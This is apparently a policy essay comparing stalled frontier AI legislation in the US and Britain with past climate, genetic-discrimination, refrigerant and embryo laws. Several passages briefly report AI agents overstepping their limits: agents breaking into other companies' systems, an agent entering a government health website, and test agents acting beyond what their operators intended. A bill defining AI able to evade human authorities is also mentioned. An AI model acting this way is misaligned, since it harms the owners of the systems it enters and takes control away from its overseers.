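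The technology industry's third argument is that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points out that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data websites would need to do so. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

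That estimate is weak evidence because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The count of state laws also includes many that have nothing to do with frontier models. Only three states had frontier laws by mid-2026, and California's and New York's are deliberately similar. Schruers worries most about small companies, but the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act would not apply to them. His complaint about contradictory laws is sound, but it supports a national standard on websites and chatbots more than it supports overriding state rules on catastrophic risk.

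Supporters of state laws disagree about what Congress should do. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

### The midterms and the lame-duck session

The election on 3 November gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may now pass frontier AI laws.

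The result began to divide the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. He hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the Democrats took over on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

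The original bill would have given the industry preemption of state laws in return for audits and reporting duties. Under Trahan's new version, companies would take on the federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. Refrigerant manufacturers accepted a similar outcome because they wanted the federal law for its own sake. Most AI companies don't want a federal law for its own sake, so they have little reason to support a bill that leaves state laws in place.

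The new House majority can pass such a bill without Republican votes, but the bill would need Republican support to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans there. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The Democrats also have yet to settle how to organize their work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

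By early December, the old Congress had taken no binding action on frontier models in its lame-duck session, which runs until January. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on building permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

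The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January would restrict exports of advanced chips to China. A security scandal at Nvidia that autumn had angered both parties, and Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip limits to the annual defence bill. Congress had also passed its refrigerant law as part of a larger bill. Nobody in the leadership had proposed adding the FRONTIER Act to the defence bill.

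## Britain's promised frontier AI bill

Parliament settled the rules for embryo research by a free vote in 1990, and British parties agreed on a climate law in 2008. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It won that year's election with a majority large enough to pass such a law without other parties' votes, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

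### From a white paper to a missing bill

In a white paper published in March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply general principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields instead of legislating. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Viscount Camrose, who was then a minister responsible for AI, later accepted that the white paper's tone had stressed "innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", but insisted that its content had not.

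Sunak changed the emphasis that November, when he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing. Early in 2024 his ministers conceded that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better. The two main parties therefore differed mostly about when to legislate at that year's election.

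Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies" at the frontier. The King's Speech that July, which listed the government's planned laws, was more cautious. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Ministers had a short bill in mind. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it would make the companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

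Ministers were due to have a draft ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was instead planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session that would also cover copyright, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. A consultation expected late that autumn had not appeared by March 2026. In a written answer that January, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, declined to give a timetable, saying the government "does not speculate" about future sessions.

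The King's Speech of May 2026 brought no frontier bill either. In June, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, promised a different law, the Regulating for Growth Bill (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). It would create an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try out AI products that existing rules hinder. Over two years, the government's plans had shifted from restraining a few AI developers to promoting wider adoption of their products.

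Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He abolished the science and technology department and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, Narayan told Reuters that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

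In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described these incidents and the government's response to Parliament at length on 7 September. He listed new security guidance, a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services, and £115 million for biosecurity and dealing with incidents involving AI agents. He did not mention a bill on frontier developers. He added that existing security practices would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That is reassuring about the technology but not about voluntary regulation, since the companies knew of those practices and had not followed them.

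### Members of every main party, but few of their leaders

The day after Narayan's statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers any AI system able to do serious damage to national security because it can displace or evade human authorities. An inspector would find this much harder to apply than the 14-day limit on embryos, because a developer may not know that a system can evade human authorities until it has done so. The bill tries to address this by also letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors".

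More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to back the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government refused, so the bill has little chance of becoming law.

The letter shows that concern crosses party lines, but it does not commit any party. In 2005, 412 MPs supported a motion for a climate bill, and the following year David Cameron, the leader of the opposition, took up the demand. The signatories of the 2026 letter were mostly backbenchers, peers and people who had left office, so Burnham can turn it down more easily than Labour could turn down Cameron's challenge.

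Parliament's committees have asked for less drastic laws. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill because of the scale of the threat to human rights (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, found among other things that nobody has to report an AI incident, that the state has no power to stop an unsafe model, and that each developer judges its own safety claims.

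The parties' official positions are further apart than these lists of names suggest. The Conservatives wrote the policy of waiting to legislate, and accepted that a law would come but set no date for it. The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto called for a regulatory framework covering AI in every sector, which is broader than Labour's promise. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill in 2023 to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators. The Lords passed it, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

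Opponents of early legislation mostly cite competition. In a Lords exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, one peer praised the government's light approach because small British AI companies were in a "global battle". He also said most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. His concern for small companies is reasonable, but a bill limited to the few largest developers would barely affect them.

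The public seems to favour a law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88 per cent of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Few people would say no to that question, because it mentions no drawbacks. British ministers have also found it easy to ignore this kind of approval when voters care more about something else.

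### What the AI Security Institute can do

The institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025. They told MPs that it would study serious risks to security and leave free speech and bias to others (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025)). It tests whether models could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud, and measures how fast these abilities are growing. In May 2026 it published test results showing that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

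It has more than a hundred technical experts, and its budget is about eight times its American counterpart's $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Narayan claimed in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies.

That access depends on the consent of developers and the American government. In 2024 a Commons committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. By October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security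 Plans*). A British law could have required any company that wanted to sell its model in Britain to allow testing, but it could not have overruled the American government.

The institute had its own incident that summer when its agents, during a test with internet access, did things their operators had not intended. It responded well by stopping the work, investigating and publishing the results, though no law required it to publish anything.

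### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, but its mandate excludes policy recommendations.

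This probably helped governments with very different views support the work. It also makes the report easy for a minister to welcome and then put aside. Kyle, who had no duty to reply to the findings, sent a copy to the chair of the Commons science committee with a letter that opened with the government's plans for economic growth (Kyle, 2025).

### Advice without a statute

The Climate Change Committee, which can only advise, still has several powers that neither AI body has:

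| | Climate Change Committee | AI Security Institute | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Parliament, by statute | Ministers | Governments at Bletchley |
| Recommends legal limits | Yes | No | No |
| Must report to Parliament | Every year | No | No |
| Government must reply | Yes | No | No |
| Main evidence | National data | Models that developers share | Published research |
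| Who could end it | Parliament | Ministers | The governments that support it |

The institute had no statutory basis, so it survived Burnham's abolition of the science department only because he wanted it to. Australia's Climate Commission, which also had no statutory basis, did not survive a change of government.

An exact copy of the Climate Change Committee would not work for AI. The committee can do most of its work from statistics the government already collects, such as how much coal the country burns. But only the developer can see an unreleased model, so an AI committee would need a legal right to examine models before it could tell Parliament much that the companies did not want to disclose.

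The government's abandoned bill would have provided part of this by making testing compulsory and giving the institute some independence. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the business committee's more ambitious plan for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training or testing, and prohibit a release.

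These powers would apply while a model is in development. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers that stage. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute should also protect the institute's relations with developers, who would probably show it less if it could punish them. The division of work resembles that in the 1990 embryo law, except that Parliament set the 14-day limit in that law, while ministers would set the limits for AI and could more easily relax them.

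### Burnham changes his mind

On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. It warned that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

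Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and had it published. His response shows how much influence an adviser without legal powers can have when the prime minister is willing to listen. But publishing the letter was his choice, whereas the Climate Change Committee's yearly reports reach Parliament whether or not the prime minister likes them.

Burnham set out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" that November. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, said many of these principles were in his committee's report (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy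 Burnham*). The committee had wanted them in British law, but Burnham presented them as goals for an international agreement and asked the companies to cooperate.

A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought the attack had done as much as the letter to change his mind. In response, he promised the cyber security bill, which was already before Parliament. It requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so its duties fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked using AI.

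Ministers have considered amending that bill to cover AI incidents and near misses. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that even this amendment might apply only to the victims of incidents. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Why the bill keeps slipping

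Donald Trump's return to office best explains the first long delay. Mediafax reported that ministers held back the narrow bill to stay in line with his administration and avoid discouraging investment. A lawyer at Lewis Silkin suspected the same "Washington effect" in February 2026 (Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*). It explains less of the delay since then, because Burnham still has no bill even though he now calls for guardrails that Trump has publicly dismissed. But a British law would bind American companies as soon as it took effect, while a proposed compact would not bind them until governments agreed to it.

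Hopes of investment reinforce this. In a speech at Bloomberg in January, Kendall (2026) listed Britain's freedom from "unnecessary red tape" among its strengths and said she expected £100 billion of investment from new AI growth zones. Ministers may fear that any AI law would undermine that message, even one that affected only a handful of companies. The business committee counters that people and firms will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Neither side has much evidence about how investors would respond to a narrow frontier law.

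A copyright dispute set back the frontier AI bill in 2025. Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists were fighting a proposal to let developers train models on protected work unless the owner objected, and peers voted to make developers disclose what they had used. By adding copyright to the bill, Kyle tied a promise that few people opposed to one of the angriest arguments in Parliament. Ministers had done the opposite with the embryo bill, keeping its most divisive question from endangering the rest. But ministers could have separated copyright from the frontier bill again at any time since, so the dispute cannot explain why the bill has still not appeared.

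Britain has few frontier AI developers of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, and the business committee notes that American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models. Ministers cite this as a reason to seek international rules first. But it is a weaker explanation for the bill's delay than it seems, because legislators in the EU and South Korea found frontier AI easier to regulate knowing that foreign companies would bear most of the cost.

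Australia is a closer comparison because it is also an American ally with few developers of its own. On 10 November its government announced plans to legislate for compulsory security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting, enforced by a new regulator (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). It has published no draft, and Britain's own record shows that an announcement may not lead to a law. The Australian government also had a stronger reason to act, because an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health websites.

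Britain's AI Security Institute may have made a law seem less urgent. Voluntary access gives ministers much of the information that compulsory testing would, without a fight with the companies or the White House, and legislating could lose them some goodwill. This argument weakened in 2026, when the Trump administration showed that it could cut off the access even without a British law.

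## What the cases share and where they differ

People credit public approval, respected advisers and supporters in every main party for the Climate Change Act. Britain still has no frontier AI bill, although the proposal for one has had all three. Working out which conditions matter means looking for them in the failures as well as the successes, so the comparison below includes Australia's carbon price, which its parliament repealed.

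| Law | Why parties agreed | Organised losers | Adviser | Whom it bound | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Act, Britain, 2008 | Competed for green credit | Weak; coal had mostly gone | Climate Change Committee | Government | In force; Conservatives promise repeal |
| Climate Act, Sweden, 2017 | Wrote the plan together | Employers, who wanted a later date | All-party committee, then Climate Policy Council | Government | In force; minister has given up on the transport target |
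| Climate Act, Denmark, 2020 | Election pressure, then a written settlement | Farmers, whose cuts came later | Council on Climate Change | Government | In force; 2030 target barely within reach |
| Zero Carbon Act, New Zealand, 2019 | Opposition joined on the last day | Strong; farmers got an easier target | Climate Change Commission | Government | In force; methane target weakened |
| Carbon price, Australia, 2011 | They did not agree | Strong; mining and power | Climate Change Authority | Companies | Repealed in 2014 |
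| Genetic discrimination law (GINA), US, 2008 | Fear kept patients from useful tests | Employers, who delayed it for years | None in practice | Insurers and employers | In force; few cases on its main purpose |
| Refrigerant law (AIM Act), US, 2020 | Manufacturers wanted a national market | Weak; some users got exceptions | None | Companies | Cap in force; some product rules relaxed |
| Embryo research law, Britain, 1990 | Free vote, so parties took no side | No industry, but strong moral opponents | Warnock committee, then the licensing authority | Laboratories and clinics | 14-day limit unchanged |

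All of these laws except Denmark's have been through a change of governing party. How well they have lasted is only loosely related to how much support they had in the original votes. New Zealand's law passed almost unanimously but lost part of its main target within about six years. Britain's embryo limit has lasted 36 years, even though both main parties were split over it.

### Getting a law passed

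Far more countries have passed climate laws than appear in the table. *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015) draws on a database of almost 500 such laws. Its main analysis counts the new laws passed each year in each of 63 countries from 1990 to 2012 and looks for what predicted the number, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

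One study found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing governments in the number of climate laws they passed. Right-wing governments passed fewer in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, but that sample is very small. Three of the five climate laws in the table come from those countries, so the table probably makes climate policy look more partisan than it is worldwide.

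The count behind that result left out "flagship" laws, the broad ones that define a country's approach. *Domestic dynamics and international influence*, a summary by Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins of their work, reports that left-leaning governments were more inclined to pass these. The centre-left was in office when all five climate laws in the table passed, so conservative parties had to decide whether to support them but never had to propose a framework law themselves.

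In well-developed democracies, governments passed fewer climate laws in election years, which suggests that most of them do not expect voters to reward them for such laws. Of the eight laws in the table, only GINA passed in the months before a general election. Competition for credit did help produce the British and Danish laws. But both main Australian parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election, and the scheme had failed within three years. Competition can lead a party leader to make a promise without persuading the MPs who have to vote for it.

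Fankhauser and colleagues also found that governments with a majority in every chamber passed more climate laws. This need not contradict the table, where only the two British laws came from single-party majority governments. A government with enough votes can pass more laws of any kind, while one without them has to find partners. Many of the laws in a list chosen for broad support will therefore come from governments that needed other parties' votes.

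The closest thing to a general condition for passing such a law is that those who stood to lose from it were weak or were compensated. The main exception is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which passed after the employers' allies lost control of the House. Compensation is less reliable than weakness. Malcolm Turnbull's deal gave Australian coal mines generous terms, but he still lost his party's leadership over it.

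Compensation has worked elsewhere, though it can involve large payments and long delays. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research across several disciplines, describes a Spanish agreement to support coal towns as their mines closed. The governing party's vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points in the affected towns compared with similar towns elsewhere. In Germany, however, coal unions won €40 billion and a closing date as late as 2038 by threatening opposition.

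Industry demand for one national rule explains the AIM Act better than it explains any other law here, but similar demand was not enough to pass a carbon cap. A group of large American companies, including DuPont and General Electric, had asked Congress for a national limit on emissions before the House passed its cap in 2009. The Senate never passed one, because coal and oil producers stood to lose far more than anyone lost from a change of refrigerant. Companies that want a rule seem to get it when the companies it would hurt are few or weak.

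Expert advisers get more credit for the passage of these laws than they deserve, since most were appointed too late to influence it. The British, Swedish, New Zealand and Australian climate bodies were all created as part of the reforms they are credited with. The British committee did raise the 2050 target before it was formally established, but the parties had agreed to legislate two years earlier. The Warnock committee is the best example of advice that came first, and even its report did not stop MPs from voting for a ban on embryo research.

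### Keeping a law in force

The database behind the 2015 study cannot show which laws last, because it records only the latest version of each law. Fankhauser and colleagues mention two repeals that it therefore handles badly, those of Australia's carbon price and Canada's Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act.

The Canadian law failed even though it had a numerical target and put a legal duty on the government. Opposition parties passed it in 2007 against the wishes of a minority Conservative government. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and repealed it the next year. Every climate law in the table also relies on something measurable, so a numerical target can hardly explain why a law lasts. A parliament can also change the target, as New Zealand's did with methane.

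Political institutions may matter more. Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, compared 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009. Instead of counting laws, he used an estimate of how far government policy raises the cost of fossil energy. If *Z* is what an extra unit of energy effectively costs its user and *p* is the world market price, the policy's contribution is

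*λ* = *Z* − *p*.

*λ* averaged $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. It was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, where policy made fossil energy cheaper.

Countries with more proportional elections had higher values of *λ*. Finnegan argues that coalitions can make voters pay for climate policy at less political risk, because voters find it harder to decide whom to blame and a party loses fewer seats from a small swing in votes. Policy was also stricter where governments routinely involved employers and unions in decisions. In those countries consumers paid much more, while the effect on producers was too small to distinguish from zero. Finnegan thinks governments won industry's consent by sparing it most of the cost.

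These are correlations among a small number of countries. Electoral rules hardly change, so the evidence on them comes from 18 national averages. The involvement of employers and unions changed over the period in only nine countries. The measure also counts a petrol tax as climate policy even if a finance minister introduced it to raise money. A high energy price in 2009 does not show that a law would survive the next election.

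Better evidence on survival comes from the 1970s, when the oil shocks hit every importing country at about the same time. Campos and colleagues summarise research by Finnegan and others, which found that countries with majoritarian elections cut fuel taxes by 20 to 40 per cent in real terms over the following decade. Countries with proportional elections and strong welfare states kept them high, provided the unions supported the taxes or stayed neutral. The same review contrasts Germany, which kept a renewable subsidy scheme costing consumers €7 billion a year, with Britain, which cut its subsidies when they cost about £1 billion.

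However, Sweden and New Zealand both elect their parliaments proportionally, and both weakened climate policy after the right took office. Proportional rules protect a policy from a small swing in votes, but they protect it much less when a whole governing coalition wants to end it or when a party the government depends on has promised cheaper petrol.

A law's survival also depends on whether its opponents have the power to change it. Finnegan argues in *Delayed Gratification* that new governments can easily overturn earlier commitments where few others can stop them. Britain and New Zealand are such countries. In Australia, by contrast, the Senate stopped Tony Abbott from abolishing three climate bodies. In 2012 Germany's upper house blocked cuts to renewable subsidies at the insistence of states with jobs in the industry. The power to block makes a law harder to pass but also harder to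 remove, which is a good reason to judge passage and survival separately.

American political scientists have studied repeal more directly. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal spending programmes created since the early 1970s. It found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme once Congress's party make-up had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined how long major laws went before Congress amended them, and found that this depended on political conditions both at the time of passage and afterwards.

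Neither result applies fully to these cases. A spending programme needs money every year, so Congress can weaken it by withholding funds, whereas a ban on genetic discrimination costs the government little to keep. An amendment can also strengthen or update a law as well as weaken it. Parliament, for example, has revised the embryo law several times without changing its central limit.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to large American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised groups. Airline deregulation lasted because the airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around it and Congress abolished the agency that had set fares. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress free to open new ones, which it did. Patashnik worked from a handful of case studies, but his argument fits the AIM Act well. Companies had invested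 in the new gases, and some went to court when the government relaxed the rules. Hardly any businesses had reorganised around Australia's carbon price in the two years it lasted.

Negotiating across parties has had mixed success in making agreements last. It helped to keep Sweden's 2030 target nearly intact in 2025, but a minister abandoned the transport target a few months later. Turnbull helped negotiate the Australian deal, but most of his MPs did not. Negotiators seem to stay committed to what they agreed, but their party does so only if they can persuade it. Denmark's settlement has not yet been tested under a government led by the right.

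### Whether the laws worked

A law can survive for decades and achieve very little. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) estimated the effect of 1,092 climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. It compared each country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output with the number of laws the country had passed, controlling for factors including income, weather, the business cycle and the rule of law.

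Each new law was associated with a fall of 0.78 per cent during its first three years and 1.79 per cent after that. If a country has *r* recent laws, *n* older ones and actual emissions of *E*, its estimated emissions without any of them are

*E*₀ = *E* × e^(0.0078*r* + 0.0179*n*).

By this estimate, a country with three recent laws and ten older ones would have emitted about 22 per cent more without them. The laws lowered global emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, or roughly 15 per cent.

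Almost all of the effect came from acts of parliament. An older act was associated with a fall of about 2.5 per cent, while executive orders had no detectable effect once acts were taken into account. This supports the view that legislation is worth the effort, though acts may simply contain stronger measures. Because the effect is larger in the long run, a parliament that repeals a law after two years, as Australia's did, loses most of the benefit. The laws had much less effect on gases other than carbon dioxide, which is consistent with New Zealand's disputes over methane.

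CCCEP's *The impact of current climate policies on greenhouse gas emissions* acknowledges that these are estimates, because nobody can observe a world without climate laws. A country that passes many laws may also have voters and companies that would have cut emissions anyway. Eskander and Fankhauser allow for fixed differences between countries, but not for a country that becomes greener over time and passes laws as a result. Their method also gives every law the same weight, so it cannot show what a framework law like Britain's achieved on its own.

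Such a law might work by leading to others. Fankhauser and colleagues found that countries passed more ordinary climate laws after they had a flagship law. As a check, they replaced each flagship with a randomly chosen ordinary law and found no such effect. But the original effect became statistically insignificant when they used stricter definitions of a flagship, which left fewer examples.

*Impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) used expert interviews, 73 according to the LSE, to examine the effects of these laws in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. The LSE says nearly 60 countries had such laws. The Grantham Research Institute's *New research concludes that climate framework laws have had a positive impact* (2024) reported that the study found a positive effect on how governments organise climate policy and on climate action. But Campos and colleagues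 cite the same study as evidence that German economic ministries could override climate goals through their control of budgets.

The review also cites research that counts Ireland as a failed attempt to copy the British Act. Both judgements may be right, because Ireland's first law, passed in 2015, was weak, but its parliament added carbon budgets in 2021.

The people interviewed included legislators, advisers and campaigners, many of whom had presumably worked on the laws and had reasons to think well of them. The study was published in March 2024, 21 months before New Zealand weakened its methane target. In 2018 Fankhauser and colleagues had similarly listed the survival of the British consensus among the Act's achievements. Neither study was careless, but both came out before anyone had seriously tried to undo the laws, which is when a law looks most successful.

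### Famous successes and missing failures

Scholars write about the British Act because it passed. Nobody has a complete list of the bills that a minister or campaigner wanted but that never reached a vote. If a condition found in every successful law was just as common among those bills, it is not evidence that the condition helped. For example, if nine out of ten successful laws and nine out of ten abandoned bills had a respected adviser, we would have no reason to think that having one helped a bill pass.

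Eight laws are also too few to separate six possible causes. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and the table can contain at most eight. Several conditions can also be partly present, and they tend to occur together. For example, companies that expect to profit from a law are likely to support it and to have few powerful opponents within their own industry.

The climate laws are not independent tests either, because four of the eight rows may partly reflect the spread of one British idea. Campaigners in New Zealand copied the British Act, and Sweden's committee visited Britain before writing its proposal. Summarizing the wider data, Fankhauser and colleagues report that similar laws elsewhere heavily influence countries.

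Whether Britain's Climate Change Act came before a crisis depends on what counts as one. The heatwave of 2003 killed tens of thousands of people in Europe, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, a year before Britain's parties committed themselves to a climate law. Climate change may have contributed to both disasters, but neither was a failure of British policy, and the main accounts of the Act do not treat either as its cause. A stricter critic could still say that the Act followed a crisis because British politicians had already seen what a warmer world might do. That would leave mainly GINA and embryo research as examples of early legislation, and much less money was at stake in those cases.

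The comparison is still useful for showing that a condition does not guarantee success, since one counterexample is enough and the failures include several. They give much weaker support for claims that a condition is necessary, or for estimates of how much it contributes.

### Does consensus silence legitimate disagreement?

Some political theorists distrust cross-party agreement itself. In *On the Political* (2005), the philosopher Chantal Mouffe argued that when the main parties agree on too much, people who disagree have no respectable party to vote for and turn to one that attacks the whole system. If she is right, a broad majority for a climate law could create the movement that later tries to repeal it.

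Research by supporters of climate policy offers some evidence for her view. Finnegan sees an advantage in governments and industry negotiating privately, because secrecy reduces the political damage from a hostile public reaction. He also finds that such bargains are associated with higher costs for consumers than for producers. A voter might fairly reply that a hostile reaction is how the public is supposed to affect the terms. Fankhauser and colleagues describe flagship laws as a kind of omnibus legislation, in which each part gets relatively little scrutiny, and see this as a way to govern on a controversial subject.

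Sweden fits Mouffe's argument best. The parties on its committee avoided the question of cost, and the one party without a seat later gained influence over the government. British MPs in 2008 had little patience with Peter Lilley's request for a cost-benefit analysis, but by 2026 his complaint was close to his party's policy.

Open conflict has done no better than cross-party agreement. Australian parties fought publicly over the carbon price for years, and the result was its repeal. The United States has argued loudly about climate change for decades and still has no national limit on carbon dioxide. Agreement on a framework also leaves parties plenty to argue about, and in Britain it did not permanently silence the Conservatives.

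The objection is much stronger against hiding a law's costs than against passing it with votes from several parties. The embryo research law shows that a lasting settlement needs neither secrecy nor unanimity. Warnock published the dissents, and MPs could have chosen a ban. Opponents lost, but they had been able to make their case. By contrast, the Commons approved Britain's net zero target in 2019 without a vote.
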